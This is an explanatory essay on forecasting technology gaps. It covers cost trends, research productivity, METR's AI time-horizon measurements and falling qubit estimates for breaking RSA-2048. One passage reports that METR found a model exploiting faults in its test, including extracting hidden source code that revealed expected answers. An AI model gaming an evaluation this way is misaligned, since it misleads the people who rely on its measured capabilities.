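For solar modules, K is 0.15. A ten-year forecast from five years of data therefore has a typical error of 0.15 × √30, or 0.82, so the forecast cost could easily be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With 33 years of data, the factor is 1.7. The forecaster must also estimate K from the same data, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured relative to the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of years of data. This multiplier is 2 for five years of data and 1.07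 for 33.

Even a long record gives a less reliable improvement rate than it seems to. The average yearly change is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, so the values in between cancel out. One unusual year at either end can skew the forecast.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only five yearly changes. They compared the errors with those from simulated technologies that had the same rates and shocks. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for the tendency of bad years to follow bad years, the errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few records are long enough to test this well.

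They also tried windows of different lengths, which gives the most direct evidence on whether rates are steady. Errors kept shrinking as the window lengthened from 4 years to 16, roughly as they would if each technology had one constant rate. If rates drifted much, old data would make forecasts worse, and a short recent window might do best. A forecaster should therefore be slow to discard an old trend for a faster or slower recent one. Less than a third of the technologies had enough data to test windows longer than 16 years, so parts of a very long record may still be out of date.

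Farmer and Lafond forecast that solar modules would keep getting about 10% cheaper each year from 2013, and gave a 5% chance that they would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer's 2026 update, renewable costs have typically stayed within the method's 95% intervals.

### When the parts improve at different rates

The update also describes how a rate can change without any change in the underlying technology. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of building solar and wind plants into the main equipment and everything else, such as installation and permits. Since 1990, solar modules and the rest of a solar plant have both become 12% cheaper a year. (In 2015 Farmer and Lafond had thought the rest was lagging behind.) Wind turbines have become 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of a wind plant haven't fallen.

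Suppose turbines make up half the cost of a wind plant, and their cost falls by 4% a year while other costs stay constant. The total cost falls by 2% in the first year. After 17 years, the turbines cost half as much and account for a third of the total, which now falls by only 1.3% a year. This decline keeps slowing even though turbine costs still fall by 4% a year. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off near $35. On this forecast, the gap never closes for a use that requires wind power at $30.

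In 1980, building a wind plant cost less than a tenth as much as building a solar plant of the same capacity. Now it costs slightly more on average. One proposed explanation is that wind turbines got cheaper partly by getting bigger, and bigger turbines are harder to put up, while solar panels have stayed about the same size.

For any technology with several parts, forecasting each part and adding the results is safer than fitting one trend to the total. The part that improves slowest will eventually dominate the total, so a trend fitted to the total will look steady for years and then turn out too optimistic.

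### The effort behind a steady trend

A steady rate may also depend on an input that is growing behind the scenes. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years for nearly half a century, a continuous growth rate of about 0.35 a year. The number of researchers needed to sustain that pace rose more than 18-fold. Research productivity, the growth per researcher, therefore fell by the same factor, or about 6.8% a year. The industry kept to Moore's law by doubling its research effort roughly every ten years.

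Research productivity also fell in fields beyond chips. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar pace for research that reduces deaths from cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85% of the firms in the sample, by an average of about 10% a year. A 2020 follow-up applied the method outside the United States, according to the blog Nintil.

When research on one technology, such as the steam engine, runs out of ideas, a new invention, such as the electric motor, can restart progress. New fields have kept the US economy growing, but only with far more researchers, because they haven't fully offset the fall in research productivity within each field. If they had, research productivity would have held up across the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues found that it has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, while research effort, measured as research spending divided by the wages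 of highly educated workers, has risen 23-fold.

These results depend on the authors' definition of an idea as something that raises performance by a fixed percentage. Under that definition, if every researcher added the same absolute amount each year, productivity would appear to fall. The authors concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The percentage definition is the right one for a forecaster who assumes exponential growth.

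A forecaster who extends the past trend in chip density is also assuming that someone will keep paying for more researchers. With that growing effort, a thousandfold increase in density takes about 20 years. If the number of researchers stops growing, the forecast depends on why research productivity is falling. If productivity keeps falling by 6.8% a year regardless of what the researchers achieve, density levels off at about 170 times its starting value, and the thousandfold gap never closes. If productivity falls only because each advance makes the next one harder, it falls more slowly as progress slows, and the gap closes in about 42 years. Bloom and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for chips because they suspect that productivity fell so quickly as a result of the rapid expansion of research.

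In AI, compute, the amount of computation developers use to train models, gets more attention than any other input. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that compute and METR's time horizons have both grown exponentially since 2019. In their model, which rules out runaway progress from software alone, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute's growth rate halved, a doubling time of 7 months would become 14, and a thousandfold gap would take 11.6 years to close instead of 5.8.

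The evidence that progress depends on compute has the same weakness as the evidence for Wright's law. Two quantities that both grew smoothly over the same years will fit a proportional relationship whether or not one causes the other. A real slowdown in compute growth would test the model, but the forecast would already be wrong by then.

### Structural breaks

Some changes in improvement rates are too large or too lasting to be ordinary noise. The cost of building coal power plants fell for decades, then began to rise around 1980. For several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Farmer and Lafond note that making electricity cleaner and safer has added to the cost of both coal and nuclear power.

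Breaks can also come from outside the technology. Investors in a solar or wind plant expect a yearly return, which makes up part of the price of electricity. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, this expected return fell by about 1% a year in most countries between the 1990s and 2020, while interest rates were falling. The trend ended in 2022, when interest rates rose sharply. A forecaster could not have predicted the timing from the history of solar panels.

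A temporary departure from a trend is easy to mistake for a lasting change. Solar costs rose for several years in the 2000s, partly because materials had become more expensive. Nagy and colleagues, whose solar data ended in 2009, reported that industry experts expected the rise to be temporary. The experts were right, and solar electricity now costs about a tenth of what it did in 2006. A forecaster who had treated the rise as a new trend would have failed to predict nearly all of that decline.

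The noisier a technology's yearly changes, the longer a forecaster takes to recognise a break in its improvement rate. Suppose the old rate is known exactly and then halves. The average of n yearly changes has a standard error of K/√n, where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. A cautious forecaster might wait until the average falls short of the old rate by twice the standard error. This takes about four years for transistors, with a rate of 0.50 and shocks of 0.24, and 36 years for solar modules, with a rate of 0.10 and shocks of 0.15. Because 36 years is too long to wait, a solar forecaster has to rely on knowing why the cost changed.

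Farmer and Lafond did not try to predict breaks, but they kept them in the data, so their measured errors include breaks about as often as they occurred in the 53 technologies. A forecaster who uses those errors has already allowed for an average risk of a break. A further allowance makes sense when there is a particular reason to expect a break, such as a subsidy about to expire or a research budget that cannot keep doubling.

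### Capabilities improve in jumps

Capability gaps are often gaps in performance, which may improve less steadily than cost. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of products reached. They counted an advance as substantial if that level improved by more than about 26% in a year.

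In 29 hand-selected capabilities, 49 of the 63 bursts of progress lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79% of the improvement on average. That figure exaggerates how uneven progress is, because choosing periods that begin with a large gain guarantees a large share for the first year. The short length of most bursts is better evidence that progress is uneven.

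Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, found little sign in their cost data that extreme shocks were more common than a bell curve would imply. Costs may change more smoothly because they average over many products and small savings, whereas the best performance on sale improves only when someone releases a better product. Like other shocks, jumps matter most for small gaps. If the gap is 20 or 30%, the date it closes may depend on a single product launch.

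M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict the jumps. Their simple model covered 204 capabilities and used four facts about the past record, such as recent improvement and the time since the last advance. A larger model added 20 indicators of the market, including competition between manufacturers and the number of new products. In tests on later years, the larger model's forecasts were less accurate than the simple model's. When its forecast chance of an advance was 20 to 30%, an advance followed only 11% of the time.

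Farmer and Lafond had expected data on production, research spending and patents to improve forecasts. All these things probably affect the rate of improvement, but so far it has been hard to beat a forecast that simply extends the trend. One reason is that a forecaster must estimate the strength of each influence from a short record, and the errors in those estimates can outweigh the benefit of the extra information. M'Hamdi and Jeong also had no data on prices or quantities sold, which might have been more informative than the catalogues they used.

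### Which technologies have records

Many of the records behind these results are only 15 or 20 years long, and a large share come from the chemical industry. Several of the chemical records stop in the early 1970s because they come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeatedly removed a random half of their technologies, so the findings don't seem to depend on any single industry. But this test can't correct for technologies that were never in the data.

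Costs also don't reflect changes in quality. A television today is much better than one from 1960, and a transistor on a modern chip differs from an early transistor sold by itself. A rate based on the price of one unit will understate progress where the unit has improved. Farmer and Lafond think that using units that account for quality would make forecasts more accurate, but adjusting every record was too much work.

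The choice of technologies probably matters more. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 of their original 66 technologies, or one in five, because their full records showed no clear improvement. They then made hindcasts from points partway through the remaining records, when a forecaster would not have known which technologies to leave out. All 66 were technologies for which someone had collected and published figures, and Lafond and colleagues warn that their own closely related data probably have a strong sample bias. For a new technology with no record, the chance of no steady improvement is probably higher than one in five.

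## How does the choice of scale change the apparent gap?

Driving range in miles and cost per watt are natural scales that few people would dispute. Many other capabilities have no natural scale, so someone has to invent one. The choice of scale can shift a forecast by years even if the technology stays the same.

### Pass or fail

Suppose a job has 50 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the job only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). At 99% per step, it completes the job about 60% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 95%. Each improvement cuts the error rate per step tenfold, but the first seems far more significant than the second.

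The table follows a system whose mistakes halve every year. The last column gives the length of job that the system completes half the time.

| Year | Mistakes per step | 50-step jobs completed | Steps in a job completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.001% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.5% | 6.6 |
| 3 | 5% | 8% | 14 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 28% | 27 |
| 5 | 1.25% | 53% | 55 |

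The completion rate rises by half a percentage point in the first two years, and a straight line through those scores reaches 50% after another two centuries. The number of steps in the last column roughly doubles every year, so going from 6.6 steps to 50 takes 2.9 doublings, or just under three years.

A customer may care only about finished jobs, since half a job can be worthless. Pass or fail is then the right way to state the requirement, but it is a poor scale for extrapolation. The forecaster can instead extrapolate mistakes per step and calculate the completion rate from that.

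### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Researchers argued about this effect in the early 2020s, when comparing language models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) scored close to zero on arithmetic, but scores jumped at that size.

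Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. In one large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under only two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the scores of GPT-3 models rose smoothly with size. They also made image-recognition models seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough rule. Wei and colleagues had themselves mentioned scoring as a possible explanation.

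Some jumps remain even with partial credit. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tests models do no better than chance until their average error in predicting text falls below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a score stuck at zero alone whether it hides steady progress or there is none.

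Where a graded scale does work, it can make forecasts possible. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, its researchers predicted how often the model would solve problems from a programming set. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), they extrapolated the logarithm of the success rate, rather than the rate itself, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation.

### How METR measures a time horizon

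METR's time horizon resembles the last column of the table, but uses human working time instead of steps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first pays skilled people to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. These people work in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and have about five years' experience on average. METR estimates the length of tasks that lack reliable timings.

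An AI agent, meaning a model with tools such as a command line, then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes through 80%.

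METR repeats this for each model and plots the horizons against release dates. It then fits straight lines to the logarithms of the horizons to get doubling times. In version 1.1, these are about 197 days over the whole record and 131 days since 2023.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

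### What the success rate is worth in time

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that in METR's first measurement, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 50% horizon is nearly 11 times as long, a difference of 3.4 doublings. Those doublings would take about 15 months at 131 days each, or 22 months at the slower long-run pace.

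If mistakes were equally likely at every step, as in the 50-step job, the 50% length would be only 3.1 times the 80% length. The real ratio is larger, partly because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty for AI. A model can fail a fairly short task every time, so giving it shorter tasks improves reliability less than it would with a constant error rate.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the prominence of the 50% figure. He calls it a low bar and points out that METR has no data at 95% or 99%, the levels of reliability many uses would need. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, because the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other. Extending the Opus 4.5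 curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 7 seconds, eleven doublings below the 50% figure, but METR has too little data to support that estimate.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

On an ordinary test, scores bunch together near the top. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. METR's time horizon rose from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o to over three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. On MMLU, however, progress appeared to slow sharply, from 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025.

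METR's test has no maximum score, but METR can locate a model's time horizon only if the model fails some tasks. If the model passes nearly all of them, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results almost as well as one of 200, so the confidence interval widens but the score does not level off.

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, that interval spans about 16 months of progress. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warned against taking the figure literally, although she works at METR and thinks highly of its tests. The test suite has few very long tasks, and the human completion times for these are more often guesses than those for shorter tasks. In version 1.1, people had done timed runs on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or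 more. Joel Becker, also of METR, told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people that long. Marcus points out that the suite can still measure models at 80% success. Claude Mythos Preview prompted the notice, but Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours, well within the range of the existing tasks. A forecaster can therefore follow the 80% trend for some time after the 50% measurements become unreliable.

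Longer tasks would keep the test useful for longer, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks off to do it.

The apparent gap also depends on how evaluators score cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the test more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's horizon estimate was 11.3 hours if these runs counted as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. At 131 days per doubling, the scoring rule alone puts the highest estimate at least 19 months of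 progress above the lowest.

METR has since turned to other kinds of test. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used only five tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model and a test of conceptual reasoning. METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

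Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgment. METR staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful. On a graded scale, however, the same work shows improvement, with the best models moving from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

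### Human time as a measure of difficulty

In May 2025 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised METR's care with its tasks but called the premise of the chart flawed. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, found it odd to rate a problem by how long an expert needs for it, such as 23 hours 37 minutes for some payment-processing code. A task that takes a person twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard for a machine. Nguyen and Fithian later found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones, which supports Marcus and Davis on this point.

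In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes METR's measurements of how long tasks take people. In the original study, METR used 286 successful human attempts at 97 tasks from its main collection, or about three per task. It recruited many of the participants through its employees' professional networks. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, which rewards slow work, but it also offered bonuses for speed. Witkin also estimates that about a third of these tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

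Errors in the timings distort the horizons more than the doubling time. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is also doubled, but the slope of the line doesn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by allowing for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about five months of progress at the recent pace.

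An error that grows with task length would be worse, because it would change the slope of the trend line. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and progress would seem slower. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Few involve scarce resources or penalize a single mistake, and none involve working with others. METR itself listed these differences from real work and scored its tasks for "messiness". Witkin points out that no model in the original study passed more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks this should have been the headline result. The gap would then have looked much larger, but progress would not necessarily have looked slower, because METR found similar rates of improvement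 on the messier and tidier tasks.

METR says its horizons describe the work of a newcomer, such as a freelancer or a recent hire, rather than someone who knows the project. It also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the economy. A 16-hour horizon on software tasks therefore can't be applied directly to work in law or film editing.

Naam compares the benchmark with records from inside AI companies. He finds that agents can handle real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. The horizons he infers from general benchmark scores are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

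A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 22 months at METR's recent pace. Part of that gap may come from measuring different people's times. Naam cites an estimate that someone expert in the particular work may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people METR times. If the company figures use insiders' times, this could explain a factor of ten, leaving a factor of 3.3, or only seven or eight months.

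Naam's second claim matters more for a forecast. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend implies. If so, the delay between the benchmark and real work grows every month.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to these two groups at each date gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling time of about 19 months. This calculation is rough because the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks in either group, but it fits Naam's claim. METR's observation of similar trends at 50% and 80% may therefore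 not hold for real work.

These company records also have weaknesses. In its first release of such data, in September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded. Researchers also gave agents more ambitious work as the agents improved, which could hold down the success rate. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so the success rate also depends on whether such tasks count as the agent's own successes. Success varied widely by type of work. In OpenAI's November figures, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

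### Money and finished projects

A scale in money can reflect both partial progress and its cost. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% cost about $2,500 in human work. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The best two achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%, which would have counted as failures on a test that required, say, 5%.

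*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) grades AI agents pass or fail on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Each agent receives the same brief and files as the professional, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. The researchers also compared the agents' work directly with one another's, and this finer scale showed steady improvement among models whose pass rates were all close to zero.

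GPT-5 passed 1.7% of the projects. If the projects had been like METR's tasks, a model with GPT-5's time horizon and a success curve as steep as Opus 4.5's would have passed more than a quarter of the median-length ones. The discrepancy reflects both the type of work and the standard for passing, since METR's tasks don't require an agent to match a professional's finished product.

In May 2026, Marcus guessed that Mythos would score under 20% on the index, and perhaps under 10%. Six months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These scores don't settle whether Marcus was right, because he was guessing about an earlier model. But a score under 20% would not have meant that the gap would stay wide for long.

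The score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, and the forecast for when it will reach 90% depends on how that rise is extrapolated. If the score keeps gaining the same number of percentage points a year, it will reach 90% in about 15 months. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will get there in just over three months and pass 100% soon afterwards, which is impossible. Extrapolating the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of projects passed, gives about nine months. This method can't forecast a score above 100%, but it assumes that progress on the last projects will be as steady as on the first, and there are too few readings to tell whether it will be.

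## Can the requirement move while the technology improves?

The forecasts so far have mostly treated the requirement as fixed. But a requirement is often an estimate of what the best known method needs, and researchers keep finding better methods. For example, the estimated number of qubits a quantum computer needs to break RSA-2048, a common encryption standard, fell from a billion in 2012 to under a million in 2025. Estimates published in 2026 are as low as 11,000, though for very different machines.

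### How a quantum computer would break RSA

An RSA-2048 public key contains a number of about 617 decimal digits, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Nobody has published a way to factor the number on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, but in 1994 Peter Shor found one for a quantum computer.

*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method by factoring 77. The 30th power of 18 is the first to leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 77, and finding that exponent is the only step that needs a quantum computer. Half the exponent is 15, and the 15th power of 18 leaves a remainder of 43. Of the numbers on either side of 43, 42 shares the factor 7 with 77, and 44 shares the factor 11.

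A *qubit* is a device that stores quantum data, which can be 0, 1 or a combination of the two. Noise easily corrupts the data, either by swapping 0 and 1 (a bit flip) or by changing how the two parts of the combination relate (a phase flip). Engineers therefore spread the data of one reliable *logical qubit* over many *physical qubits*, the actual devices, and constantly check them for errors. In the surface code, the most practical scheme so far, physical qubits sit in a flat grid and interact only with their neighbours. The grid is fairly easy to build, but each logical qubit can require about 1,000 physical ones. The estimates below count physical qubits unless otherwise noted.

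### The dates in April 2025

In his April 2025 talk, Jaques started from the best complete estimate at the time. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, had put the requirement at 20 million qubits. Google's newest chip had 105, which left a gap of about 200,000 times. Google had gone from 72 qubits in 2022 to 105 in 2024, an improvement rate of 0.189 a year, or a doubling every 3.7 years. At that rate,

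time = ln(20,000,000 / 105) / 0.189 = 64 years

which gives 2088. If qubit numbers instead double every 18 months, the formula gives 26 years, or 2050. Jaques's own chart, which also follows error rates, gives 2052.

On the faster schedule, quantum computers factor 77 in 2032. In 2044 they do chemistry that ordinary computers can't, and in 2049 they factor larger numbers than ordinary computers can factor today. They break RSA-2048 in 2052. Anyone waiting for impressive factoring before worrying about RSA would therefore get very little warning.

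Jaques then considered what might bring the dates forward. Two new algorithms might reduce the resources needed, but he expected at most a tenfold reduction, if any. He still thought RSA was probably easier to break than the 20 million figure implied. Researchers had improved several parts of the calculation since 2019, but nobody had yet combined these improvements into a new complete estimate.

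### A twentyfold cut

The next month, Gidney (2025) published one in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*. He calculated 897,864 qubits running for 4.96 days, and rounded up to a million qubits and a week to leave some slack. He kept the 2019 hardware assumptions: a square grid with connections only between neighbours, one error per 1,000 operations, a microsecond for each round of error checking, and 10 microseconds for the control system to react.

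The reduction came mainly from three recent advances. In 2024, Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to do the arithmetic approximately, using small pieces of the very large intermediate numbers, which cut the number of logical qubits from about 6,000 to about 1,400. A second layer of error correction let the machine store idle logical qubits three times as densely. A technique called magic state cultivation shrank the area the machine needs to prepare for its most resource-intensive operations. According to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, the approximate arithmetic originally took 1,000 times as many operations as earlier methods, and Gidney's team reduced that to twice as many.

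The smaller machine is also slower. Multiplying qubits by running time gives 6.7 million qubit-days for the 2019 design and 4.5 million for the 2025 one, a saving of only a third. Gidney achieved most of the reduction in qubits by accepting a longer running time. That suits someone who can wait a week to read an old secret, but not someone who needs the answer the same day.

On Jaques's scale, which counts only qubits, a twentyfold cut in the requirement equals 4.3 doublings. If qubit counts double every 18 months, that brings his date forward 6.5 years, from 2052 to about 2045. At Google's actual rate of growth, it brings the date forward 16 years, from 2088 to 2072. Google's chips contributed nothing to this change. Its leading processor still had 105 qubits in 2026, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*.

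### Lower estimates for different machines

Gidney saw no way to reduce the number by another factor of ten without changing the hardware assumptions, and in 2026 three groups changed those assumptions.

*The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) keeps Gidney's error rate and timings but replaces the surface code with low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes. One block of 1,020 physical qubits stores 16 logical qubits, or about 64 physical qubits per logical qubit. Gidney's design uses 430 for an idle logical qubit and 1,352 for an active one. With LDPC codes, 94,000 physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in a month.

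In 2025, Jaques calculated that a machine using LDPC codes might be only ten doublings away, which gave a date of 2039. Ten doublings from 105 qubits is about 108,000, close to the figure Webster and colleagues later calculated. But Jaques noted that the codes need connections between distant qubits, and that it was unclear how to compute with data stored in them. Webster and colleagues offer a method of computing and limit the connections to qubits within a block. They leave the design of a fast enough error decoder to future work.

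In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a Google paper, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) point out that each qubit in this design needs up to ten connections, some of which cross over others. They think a machine with several times as many qubits in a plain grid would probably be easier to build.

In March 2026 the start-up Oratomic published *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an estimate for qubits made of single atoms, which lasers can move around so that any two can interact. The figure in the title is for elliptic-curve encryption, which is easier for a quantum computer to break than RSA-2048. Breaking RSA-2048 would take at least 11,000 atoms, and Physics World reports that the smallest version would need 120 years. A larger version with 102,000 atoms could take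 97 days, if the machine can do over a thousand of the resource-intensive operations at once.

The lowest estimate with a short running time comes from Pappalardo and colleagues at the company Alice & Bob, in October 2026. Their machine uses cat qubits, a type of superconducting qubit that strongly resists bit flips, so error correction has to handle only phase flips. It needs 22,593 cat qubits and takes 3.14 days. However, the calculation assumes no bit flips, and in practice each qubit would have to go about 100 years without one, far longer than anyone has measured.

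| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Time per error check | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, as reported by Google | 1 billion | not given | 1 microsecond | Plain grid |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 1 microsecond | Plain grid |
| Gidney, May 2025 | 0.9 million | 5 days | 1 microsecond | Plain grid |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | 94,000 | 1 month | 1 microsecond | Longer connections |
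| Cain and colleagues, March 2026, smallest | 11,000 | about 120 years | 1 millisecond | Movable atoms |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026, fastest | 102,000 | 97 days | 1 millisecond | Movable atoms |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3 days | 1 microsecond | Cat qubits without bit flips |

### Which figures can be compared

Only the first three rows describe the same kind of machine, so only they show how far the requirement has fallen for fixed hardware. For this reason, Babbush and colleagues leave estimates that assume more ambitious hardware out of their chart.

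A difference in speed alone can make two qubit counts incomparable. Andersen and Greplova (2026), in *Expert commentary*, note that atomic qubits are about 1,000 times slower than qubits on a chip. Webster and colleagues calculated that, to finish within a month at the same error rate, their own design needs 94,000 qubits if each error check takes a microsecond and 9.5 million if it takes a millisecond.

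A forecast has to compare the requirement with the present performance of the same kind of hardware. Physicists have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, and a requirement of 11,000 is less than twice that. But nobody has yet computed with that array, and the largest atomic machines that have run error-corrected computations used up to about 500 atoms. The 97-day design needs 200 times as many. It also assumes that an error check takes one millisecond, while recent experiments took several. For atoms, Andersen and Greplova regard speed, stability and control as harder problems than the number of qubits. A forecast for cat qubits likewise has to track both how many a company can build and how long they last without a bit flip.

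A low estimate for a new kind of machine adds another route to the same goal, but doesn't make the old machine easier to build. The gap closes as soon as any route succeeds, so a forecaster should estimate a date for each route and combine the estimates. If two independent routes each have a 50% chance of success by 2040, the chance that at least one succeeds by then is 75%. Real routes are less independent, because the same discovery in error correction may help both and the same unforeseen problem may delay both.

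### When both ends move

Suppose performance p grows at a steady rate μ while the requirement R falls at a steady rate ρ:

p_t = p_0 · e^(μt)

R_t = R_0 · e^(−ρt)

The gap closes when the two are equal. Setting p_t equal to R_t and taking logarithms gives ln(p_0) + μt = ln(R_0) − ρt, so

time = ln(R_0 / p_0) / (μ + ρ)

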